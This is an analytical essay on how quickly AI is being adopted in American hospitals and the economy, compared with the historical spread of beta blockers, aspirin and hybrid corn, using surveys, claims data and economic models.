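Claims data count patients, so they are closer to what Skinner and Staiger used. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, searched the records of about 16 million privately insured American adults for billing codes specific to AI software. Between 2018 and 2023, doctors billed for AI software in the care of 8,272 of these adults, or about one in 1,900. Annual use grew from 335 services to 6,939. Three quarters of all the services used software that estimates blood flow in the heart's arteries from a CT scan.

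The number of Medicare patients receiving AI services that have their own billing codes also grew, from 2,582 in 2018 to 104,769 in 2023, according to *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries*, an analysis by the law and consulting firm Manatt.

These numbers cover only AI with its own billing code, which excludes most of the tools in the hospital surveys, and they end in 2023, before most of the recent growth. A billing code also does not guarantee payment. Medicare paid only about a third of radiologists' claims for AI software from 2018 to 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.

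### Why the figures don't match the beta blocker figures

Skinner and Staiger measured the share of suitable patients who received a drug. A hospital that gave it to 5 percent of them would add very little to that share, but would count as a full adopter by the standard of most AI surveys. By that standard, nearly every American hospital had probably adopted beta blockers by 1995, since even the slowest fifth gave them to 31 percent of heart attack patients. Comparing the 77 percent of hospitals with generative AI to the 69 percent of suitable patients who got beta blockers in the median state in 2000/01 therefore doesn't show that AI spread further in three years than the drug did in sixteen.

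The claims data, by contrast, greatly understate use among patients who might benefit. The one-in-1,900 figure from Zhang's group is a share of all insured adults, most of whom did not need a heart scan.

A proper comparison would need the share of suitable patients whose care AI changed. This share is harder to define for software than for a pill. For example, a hospital's computer may calculate a risk score for every patient without any doctor acting on it.

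### AI that drafts clinical notes

The most widespread use of generative AI in hospitals is "ambient" documentation. The software records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a clinical note, which the doctor checks. In 2025, 73 percent of hospitals reported using it, according to Richwine and colleagues.

Yang and Graetz (2026), in *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors*, got a similar result without a survey. They used customer records from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, and found that 62.6 percent of the hospitals using Epic had adopted a note-drafting tool by June 2025. But they counted every hospital in a health system as an adopter if the system had introduced a tool or was introducing one.

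The share of doctors who use these tools is much smaller than the share of hospitals that do. Laurent cites a survey of 43 health systems in which all had at least begun a pilot but only 14 percent had deployed the software fully. He also cites the Peterson Health Technology Institute, which reported that where hospitals offered the software to all clinicians, typically 20 to 50 percent kept using it. If the 73 percent of hospitals had all offered it to every clinician, roughly 15 to 37 percent of hospital clinicians would be using it. In the AMA survey, 28 percent of physicians used AI for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes. The groups and categories differ, but the share of doctors using these tools seems much closer to a quarter than to three quarters.

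Even a quarter would be fast for such a new product. Unlike beta blockers, it benefits doctors directly, and they can notice the benefit within days. Yang and Graetz cite an estimate that doctors spend nearly two hours on documentation for every hour with patients.

Hospitals adopted note-drafting AI quickly, before it had been proven to improve patients' health, and it still has not been. Yang and Graetz describe early findings that the tools may reduce the documentation burden, but most of the research they reviewed covered short-term effects on clinicians, such as time spent on notes and work after hours. They call for studies of quality of care and patient outcomes.

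### AI-supported mammography

The evidence for AI in breast cancer screening is much stronger. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, researchers compared the usual reading of mammograms by two radiologists with AI-supported reading, in which a single radiologist read the lower-risk images. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, and AI did not increase false alarms. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

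The 80.5 percent is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening. It can rise because screening picks up slow-growing tumors that would never have caused harm. The number of cancers that appeared between screenings is more telling. It was 12 percent lower with AI, though the difference could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that AI can save radiologists' time without missing more cancers, but it doesn't show that fewer women will die.

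It is too soon to call adoption slow, because the full results are less than a year old. The American figures are little help in judging this. In 2025, 55 percent of American hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images, but that covers images of every kind, and none of the billing codes in Zhang's study was for mammography. American radiologists also usually read mammograms alone, so there is usually no second reading for AI to eliminate.

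Computer-aided detection, an older kind of mammography software, spread without good evidence, and payment seems to have mattered more than proof that it worked. The software, which marks suspicious areas for the radiologist, was approved by US regulators in 1998. Its use spread after Medicare began paying for it in 2001, although large studies later found that it did not make diagnosis more accurate (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026, *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care*).

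### Which hospitals use AI, and whether they check it

Hospitals differ widely in their use of AI. The table gives the shares of hospitals with predictive AI (Chang and colleagues) and with generative AI (Everson and colleagues) built into the health record in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 27% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 42% |
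| Rural | 56% | 25% |
| Urban | 81% | 36% |
| Independent | 37% | 16% |
| Part of a health system | 86% | 39% |
| Nonprofit | 80% | 41% |
| For-profit | 69% | 7% |
| Non-teaching | – | 26% |
| Major teaching | – | 54% |

Many of these differences overlap, since large hospitals are more likely to be teaching hospitals and to belong to a health system. When Richwine and colleagues separated them statistically for 2025, using Epic and belonging to a health system were the best predictors of generative AI use. Hospitals that used Epic were 20 percentage points more likely to use generative AI, and those in a health system were 16 points more likely. Hospitals with the highest profit margins were also more likely to use AI, and those in the most deprived areas were about 6 points less likely.

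Yang and Graetz found no effect of teaching status on the adoption of note-drafting tools after similar adjustments. Among hospitals using Epic, adoption was higher in the South (70 percent) than in the Midwest (55 percent), whereas hybrid corn reached the Midwest before the South. A hospital's software supplier and owner seem to matter more for the adoption of these tools than a general willingness to try new things.

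The claims data suggest even larger regional gaps. In 2023, doctors billed Medicare for AI services for 136 beneficiaries per million in Vermont and nearly 13,000 per million in Minnesota, though Manatt notes that a Mayo Clinic trial may have inflated Minnesota's figure. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) found that use was much more likely in richer areas, metropolitan areas, and areas with academic medical centers.

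Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 82 percent had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, 74 percent had evaluated some for bias, and 79 percent had monitored some after introducing them. Fewer had done so for all or most of their models (71 percent for accuracy, 57 percent for bias and 58 percent for monitoring), according to Chang and colleagues. These figures are based on the hospitals' own reports and don't measure how good the checks were.

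The most careful hospitals were slower to start using generative AI. Everson and colleagues found that 40 percent of hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models already used generative AI, and another 40 percent planned to within a year. Among hospitals that did only one of the checks, 61 percent already used it. This difference may resemble the one Skinner and Staiger found between "smart" and "aggressive" hospitals. But the survey has no data on patients, so it can't show whether the cautious hospitals were right to wait.

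### Two models of the barriers

Fooken and colleagues published a model in November 2026 of why doctors might welcome AI at first and later resist it. It assumes that doctors earn a fee for each review, such as a radiologist's written report on a scan. Their gain from each case handled with AI is

s(q) = B(q) − θx(q)

Here q is how capable the AI is, B is the money it saves them by helping with their work, x is the number of paid reviews it replaces, and θ is their profit on each review.

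Suppose the profit on a review is $50 and AI assistance saves $25 per case, the same proportions as in the paper's example. While the AI can only assist, for instance by taking measurements, doctors gain $25 per case. Once it can write the whole report, they lose the $50 profit, so they are $25 worse off even if they keep the $25 saving. In practice, some scans are easier than others, so AI replaces reviews gradually, and the doctors' gain rises, peaks and eventually falls below zero.

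A public or private insurer decides how widely to pay for AI, and doctors can influence that decision through lobbying or advisory roles. Suppose the insurer counts a dollar of benefit to patients twice as much as a dollar to doctors. If doctors lose $25 on each case, the insurer will stop extending AI when one more case would still be worth $12.50 to patients. As AI improves, it replaces more reviews, doctors lose more, and the benefit that patients miss on that next case grows. Adoption can still be rising, but it falls short of what would be best for patients. While doctors are gaining from AI, their influence instead leads to more adoption than is best for patients.

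If doctors can also influence how many human reviews the rules require, they will accept more AI in return for extra reviews, and patients will pay for reviews that are worth less to them than they cost. This result depends on how doctors are paid. Danish hospital radiologists are salaried, so they do not directly lose a fee when AI replaces a reading.

In 2020, American radiology's professional bodies supported AI that assists radiologists and opposed AI that reads scans without them. They argued that the AI's performance might vary from one site to another, which would be a good reason for caution even if no one's income were at stake. Fooken's group does not claim to know the professional bodies' motives.

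The second model concerns AI that is useful mainly when many doctors change how they work. Ercole's *The partial adoption trap* (2026) uses note-drafting software in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) as its main example. The NHS has committed to introducing the software nationally and hopes it will let doctors see more patients. But a doctor who finishes notes sooner won't see more patients if the clinic still books the same number of appointments.

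In Ercole's model, each doctor can reject the tool, adopt it partially (using it to save time on notes) or adopt it genuinely (also reorganizing the working day around it). To use invented numbers, partial adoption might bring a benefit of 3 and a burden of 1, for a net gain of 2 whatever colleagues do. Genuine adoption might bring a direct benefit of 2 and a burden of 4, plus a share of the gains from a reorganized clinic, worth up to 6 if enough colleagues take part. A doctor who adopts the tool genuinely would then end up at −2 if no colleagues did the same and at 4 if they all did.

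Both outcomes are stable because doctors copy whichever choice is working better for their colleagues. With these numbers, genuine adoption benefits doctors more than partial adoption only when the shared gain exceeds 4, or two thirds of its maximum. Below that point, doctors return to partial adoption. Partial adoption is harder to leave if doctors expect management to keep the gains, or if colleagues disapprove of those who change. Subsidizing individual doctors may therefore achieve little unless enough of a team changes together. Ercole's partial adopters would also count as users in every survey above.

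Both models are theoretical, and neither Fooken's group nor Ercole estimated from data how much doctors gain or lose. The fast spread of note-drafting AI also fits much simpler explanations, such as doctors' dislike of paperwork.

### How soon productivity will rise

A team including the Harvard economist David Cutler estimated that AI could raise the productivity of American health care by 5 to 10 percent within five years, saving $200 billion to $360 billion. Baily and Kane (2025), in *AI in the Health Care Sector*, accept that gains of this size are possible but expect them to take longer. Their main reason is that doctors and hospitals largely control how they work and face little market pressure to change. They also point out that doctors may decline to use a tool their hospital has bought, and that earlier technology left many doctors skeptical. One Stanford doctor they quote said that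 admitting a patient took 45 minutes on paper and an hour and 45 minutes with electronic records.

Baily and Kane accept that use could spread quickly once some hospitals show that AI lets the same staff treat more patients, since insurers would then start to expect the savings. They wrote in April 2025, before most of the growth in the hospital surveys, so their description of many applications as early-stage soon became dated. Their doubt about achieving savings within five years has held up better, because the surveys record only that hospitals have the tools.

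## Arguments for and against predicting AI adoption from this record

An argument from the medical record to AI would run roughly like this:

1. Treatments that were cheap and proven still took about two decades to become routine.
2. The delay came from people and organizations, who had to learn about the treatment, trust it and change their habits. It did not come from faults in the treatment.
3. AI has to pass through the same people and organizations, and making it more capable won't speed them up much.
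4. So AI will probably take decades to reach most of the places where it would help.

The claim that better AI won't make people adopt it faster is the most disputed, and it can't be tested with the heart attack data. Aspirin was the same drug in 1995 as in 1975, so nobody could observe how doctors would have responded if it had improved every few months.

Skinner and Staiger have not used this record to predict AI adoption. Skinner's Dartmouth research profile lists the spread of "beneficial and harmful" medical innovations among his interests but does not mention AI. No published forecast of AI adoption seems to rest on their two papers. The closest thing is a comment under an essay by Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of progress. The commenter said that good medical practice takes at least a decade to spread through a country even when the evidence is clear. People who expect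 AI to spread slowly usually cite steam, electricity and computers instead.

### What the forecasters claim

In *Big tech transitions are slow*, Crawford (2024) points out that Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, but factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, and ships and railways took about a hundred years. Electric motors took about fifty years to transform factories. Owners had to replace one central engine with a motor on each machine, and then rearrange the machines to suit the flow of work. Crawford guesses that the transition to AI will also take decades.

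Beta blockers are a better precedent than steam for the claim that people and organizations are slow to adopt technology that already works. The drug needed no further development, whereas much of the delay in adopting steam came from the engine itself. Early engines were heavy, wasted fuel and could pump but not turn a wheel, so their history supports a different claim, that new technologies take a long time to become good.

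In *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* ("GPT" here means "general purpose technology"), the economist Robin Hanson expects AI to take decades to have a noticeable effect on economic growth or on how many people work. Cowen (2025), in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, notes that electricity arguably took up to forty years to spread and expects AI to be faster. He estimates, in what he calls "very much a guess", that AI will add half a percentage point a year to growth. At that rate, the economy would be about 16 percent larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been.

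The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the most detailed case for slow AI adoption, in their essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide the process into invention, product development, individual adoption, and changes to organizations, laws and norms, as Steve Newman explains in *Lab vs. Life*. They expect the economic and social effects to unfold "on the timescale of decades". In their 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that they would expect this even if AI's capabilities continued to advance rapidly.

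These forecasts are mostly about economic effects, so a large number of users doesn't refute them.

### Workers and firms

Half of American adults now use AI, according to a survey covered in Northeastern Global News' *Half of US adults now use AI*. The share of employees using AI at work doubled from 20 percent in 2023 to 40 percent in 2025, according to the *Economic Index*, a series of reports by Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that AI has spread faster among working-age Americans than the internet or personal computers did at similar points after their first mass-market products.

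Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing the adoption of chatbots with that of personal computers, because a computer was expensive, a chatbot is cheap or free, and the comparison ignores how much people use each one. In an example of theirs that Newman quotes, about 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all work hours. That estimate is more than two years old, and the share has probably risen a lot since. The objection still applies to any figure that counts a person who asks one question a week as a user.

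Narayanan and Kapoor point out that about 11 percent of doctors used AI to help with diagnosis in 2023 and 12 percent in 2024, when the American Medical Association's headline figures for AI use were already much higher. Diagnostic use reached 17 percent in the association's 2026 survey, so it is growing faster than before, but it remains far below doctors' overall use of AI.

Adoption also varies greatly by industry. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts reported use at 18 percent in the American information sector and 1.4 percent in construction and agriculture. *The emerging AI 'revolution tranquille' in America* (2025) found that only a small minority of American firms used AI, and interpreted this as the early part of an S-curve. That may well be right, but a small share of users can't establish it, because technologies that fail also start with few users. The early part of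 a curve also gives little information about its ceiling. Griliches could estimate ceilings for hybrid corn because he had the later data.

Management seems to affect AI adoption, as it did the adoption of beta blockers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of generative AI in European workplaces, cites research across several countries in which workers used AI more where personnel management was better and managers gave them tools, training and explicit approval. It also cites work by Humlum and Vestergaard, who found that employers' encouragement substantially raised use and that their restrictions were a leading barrier. But a worker can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Hospital patients in 1995 could not get beta blockers on their own, so poor management may slow AI less than it slowed the drug.

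### Income, education and social capital

Skinner and Staiger found that heart attack patients were more likely to get beta blockers in states with high social capital and good schooling, but not much more likely in richer states. AI use follows a somewhat different pattern.

In data from August 2025, Anthropic (2025) found that a state with 1 percent higher output per person had about 1.8 percent higher use of Claude per person, though income explained less than half of the variation between states. By November, the share of workers in computer and mathematical jobs explained more, nearly two thirds of the variation, according to Anthropic (2026). Part of this relationship must reflect the product, since about a third of conversations with Claude concerned such work.

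Microsoft's data are less tied to programming. Its *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* (2026) puts average use at 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones, and describes colleges and universities as another strong influence. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) puts use at 36.3 percent in Maryland, 35.7 in Utah and 35.3 in Texas, compared with 31.3 nationally. Texas adopted hybrid corn late, so a state that is late with one technology is not always late with the next, though one state is not much evidence against a correlation across 31 states.

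Daepp and Counts (2025), in *The Emerging Generative Artificial Intelligence Divide in the United States*, found that education was the strongest positive predictor of awareness of generative AI across counties. This is consistent with Skinner and Staiger's evidence on education, but it is a weaker measure of adoption because people can be aware of a tool without using it. Nobody appears to have tested whether social capital predicts AI use by state, though the test would be fairly easy because the social capital index and the usage data both exist.

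On present evidence, AI looks more like the home computer than the beta blocker. In Skinner and Staiger's analysis, home computers were associated with social capital. They were also more strongly associated than beta blockers with the factor that reflected income and population density.

States with lower AI use have also been catching up. Anthropic estimated in January 2026 that use of Claude per person could be equal across states within two to five years, compared with about half a century for important technologies of the 20th century. Anthropic based the estimate on a single three-month change and warned that it was very uncertain. Two months later, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) revised it to five to nine years. The top five states' share of per-person use had fallen from 30 to 24 percent since August 2025. If use were equal across states, their share would be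 about 10 percent.

Skinner and Staiger's slow hospitals did not catch up, even though the gap for any single treatment eventually closes in their model. With diffusion rates of 0.10 and 0.05, two hospitals are 25 percentage points apart after ten years and 11 points apart after forty. The lag persists because new treatments keep arriving and the slow hospital is slow to adopt each one. Equal use of chatbots across states would therefore show that one product had spread evenly, though possibly at a low level. States could still differ for a long time in how soon they adopt later products.

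### Which cases resemble AI

Economists study beta blockers partly because the drugs spread slowly, so a forecaster who takes a base rate from well-known delays like this one will predict a long delay. The table compares the slow cases with faster ones and gives the measure used for each. The AI figures are the ones Newman quotes.

| Case | Clock starts | Measure | Level reached | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
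| Tetracycline, Illinois towns | Introduction | Doctors who had used it | Nearly 90% | 1.4 |
| Drug-eluting stents, US | Approval, April 2003 | Share of stents placed | 59% | Under 2 |
| Hybrid corn, two Iowa communities | First adopters, 1928 | Farmers who had adopted it | 99% | 13 |
| Aspirin, US | Start of diffusion, 1975 | Heart attack patients | 80% | About 20 |
| Aspirin, US | Standard guidelines, 1988 | Heart attack patients | 80% | About 7 |
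| Beta blockers, US | Review of trials, 1985 | Heart attack patients | 47% | About 10 |
| Beta blockers, median US state | Review of trials, 1985 | Suitable patients | 68–69% | About 16 |
| Generative AI, US | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Adults who used it | 40% | Under 2 |
| Generative AI, US | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Share of work hours | 0.5–3.5% | Under 2 |

In the same hospitals and years, doctors gave aspirin to 80 percent of heart attack patients and beta blockers to 47 percent. General slowness in American medicine can't explain that difference, so even within one disease, a forecaster needs to know something about the treatment.

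In the two fastest medical cases, tetracycline and stents, doctors replaced one product with another within a familiar routine, and companies had strong reasons to promote the change. Software that drafts clinical notes is similar, but AI that requires a clinic to reorganize is more like the electric motor. Ercole makes this distinction within health care, between tools that improve one task for the clinician who adopts them and AI meant to restructure how patients move through the system. The single-task tools have spread much further.

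Different uses of AI have different precedents, so it would be a mistake to look for one adoption rate. Tetracycline and stents are the better precedents for a tool that one person can start using immediately. Beta blockers are a reasonable precedent for a practice that nobody sells and whose benefit is not visible. Many of the hoped-for uses of AI in hospitals are probably more like electric motors, and the history of medical treatments has no good example of that kind.

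The writer oliviahelens makes a more basic criticism in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, arguing that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with past technologies. This is logically correct. Hybrid corn also arrived gradually at first, then took over most of Iowa in four years. But while the criticism removes a reason to expect slow adoption, it isn't a reason to expect fast adoption.

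### Availability or proof

The two aspirin rows differ by 13 years only because they use different starting dates. One starts in 1975, which Skinner and Staiger chose as the start of diffusion, and the other in 1988, by which time the drug was in standard guidelines. The delay for beta blockers also depends on the starting date. The usual figure is measured from proof, but doctors had already used the drugs for other conditions for decades, so measuring from availability would make the delay much longer.

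The choice of starting date matters even more for AI, because many products spread before anyone has proved that they help. Note-drafting software reached most American hospitals within a few years of becoming available, but no one has yet proved that it improves patients' health, so its delay after proof can't be measured. For AI-supported mammography, that delay can be counted from January 2026 at the earliest. A comparison of beta blockers since 1985 with chatbots since 2022 sets a delay after proof against a delay after launch, and AI should look faster for that reason alone.

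AI products also change while they spread. Narayanan and Kapoor report that almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. They offer this as evidence of slow diffusion, but they also report that use rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5, which chose the model automatically. Use rose because people no longer had to choose a model, not because they had slowly come to appreciate the better ones. No drug company could have removed the need to choose aspirin in the same way.

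### Faster progress in Skinner and Staiger's model

Skinner and Staiger did not apply their model to AI, and the calculations below are only an illustration. In the model, a hospital trails the frontier by (1 − p)/p years, where p is its diffusion rate. If the frontier advances by α each year, the gap in results is

α(1 − p)/p

A hospital with a p of 0.05 is 19 years behind. If the frontier adds one unit of benefit a year, the hospital is missing 19 units. If the frontier adds two units a year and p stays the same, the hospital is still 19 years behind but is missing 38 units.

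However, p should not stay the same, because hospitals in the model weigh the cost of speed against the size of the gap, and a faster frontier makes it more worthwhile to catch up. How much p rises depends on the cost of speed, which nobody knows. Suppose that each further increase in p costs more in proportion to p itself, and that hospitals discount the future at 5 percent a year. Starting from a p of 0.05, the results are:

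| Frontier growth per year | Diffusion rate (p) | Lag | Gap in results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 19 years | 19 |
| 2 | 0.065 | 14 years | 29 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 7.5 years | 75 |

If the frontier speeds up and nothing else changes, the lag shrinks and the gap grows, whatever cost is assumed. In the model, a hospital chooses a higher p only if it has more to gain, and what it has to gain is the gap, so p can rise only if the gap widens. On this account, two forecasters who disagree about whether AI adoption is "slow" could both be right, because organizations could be adopting faster than they used to while using a smaller part of what is possible.

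One reason to doubt that the model fits AI is that better AI may not raise the reward for the people who decide whether to adopt it. In Fooken and colleagues' theory, doctors paid per review can eventually lose from better AI, and they resist it earlier if it replaces more of their reviews. For such doctors, p could fall as the frontier advances.

The other concerns updates. Skinner and Staiger treat each innovation as something a hospital must adopt separately, but a hospital that already uses an AI product may receive the next version without making a new decision. Suppose half of each year's advance arrives this way and the hospital benefits from it at once. The gap would then be half as large, equivalent to a lag of 9.5 years instead of 19 if p is 0.05. Automatic updates help only hospitals that already have the product, however, so the rest could fall further behind them.

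An update can also deliver a tool that doesn't work. Newman quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's example of Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals therefore have good reason to check updates before using them, and checking takes time.

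### Why AI might spread faster than its precedents

AI has several practical advantages over beta blockers. Companies market it heavily, and it runs on computers and phones that people already own. Hanson quotes the business researcher Andrew McAfee, who expects generative AI to take effect sooner than steam or electricity did because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that many firms have still struggled to get economic value from AI. McAfee's points explain well why so many people have tried AI, but they are less useful for predicting whether a hospital will change its staffing, which is where most of the savings would have to come from.

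Newman suggests a stronger argument, that AI might adapt itself to the job. Factory owners had to redesign their buildings around the electric motor, but a sufficiently capable AI could itself learn a hospital's procedures, connect its software and train its staff. Skinner and Staiger thought good managers and respected colleagues helped some hospitals adopt treatments quickly, and AI might play the same role in slow hospitals.

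The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in a proposal that Newman describes, in which a company could copy AI equivalents of its best engineers a million times, with their judgment and unwritten knowledge intact. A hospital can't copy a good cardiologist, so doctors have to learn a practice from colleagues, which is one likely cause of the beta blocker delay. If AI workers can be copied in this way, that cause wouldn't apply to them. An employer might also be able to put an AI worker into an existing job, much as it would hire a person, without redesigning anything first.

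Cowen answers that the people still involved will limit the gains. If AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, regulators would still have to approve them at their own pace. Where people and AI work together, the weakest member may limit how well the team does, and that member will increasingly be the person. This argument is persuasive for drug approval, but less so for work that AI can do from start to finish. Cowen makes an exception for some specialized calculations where the AI needs no human collaborator.

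Competition could also speed up adoption, because firms that adopt AI quickly may drive out those that don't. Newman mentions Uber, which disregarded taxi laws and grew anyway. Hospitals faced little of this pressure, because slow adopters lost few heart attack patients to faster ones. Forecasts based on the medical record may therefore underestimate how quickly AI will spread in industries where customers can easily leave.

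The law slows adoption in medicine, but perhaps not permanently. Fooken and colleagues cite research suggesting that liability law tends to protect doctors who follow the usual standard of care over those who follow an AI's recommendation. If AI became part of that standard, the same rule would start to penalize doctors who ignored it. Regulation also does not always require a doctor's review, and Medicare already pays for an AI examination that diagnoses diabetic eye disease without one.

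### Use inside AI companies

This evidence doesn't help much in predicting how fast AI companies will use their own systems. An AI company already knows about its model and doesn't have to negotiate a price or wait for an insurer to cover it. Its engineers can test the model on their own work the day it is ready, and the company gains directly if they work faster.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes a company that uses AI researchers to build better AI researchers, largely inside its own laboratory. Even if hospitals took twenty years to adopt the results, that would not delay any of the early steps.

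Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can improve so far ahead of its use. Newman illustrates their view by comparing AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and surpassed every human player within hours, while Waymo's cars needed about two decades of development because their makers had to learn from real roads. Slow adoption will also slow the improvement of AI if most valuable skills are like driving, since developers will lack the experience they need, but not if enough of AI research is like chess, with results that a computer can check quickly.

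In his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the scenario's co-author Scott Alexander treated AI that improves itself as a central point of disagreement. They answered that the main obstacles lie outside the AI, so better technical design can't remove them. This answer is reasonable for hospitals but weaker for a laboratory that controls its own computers, staff and rules. In a footnote, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI does become able to improve itself in this way.
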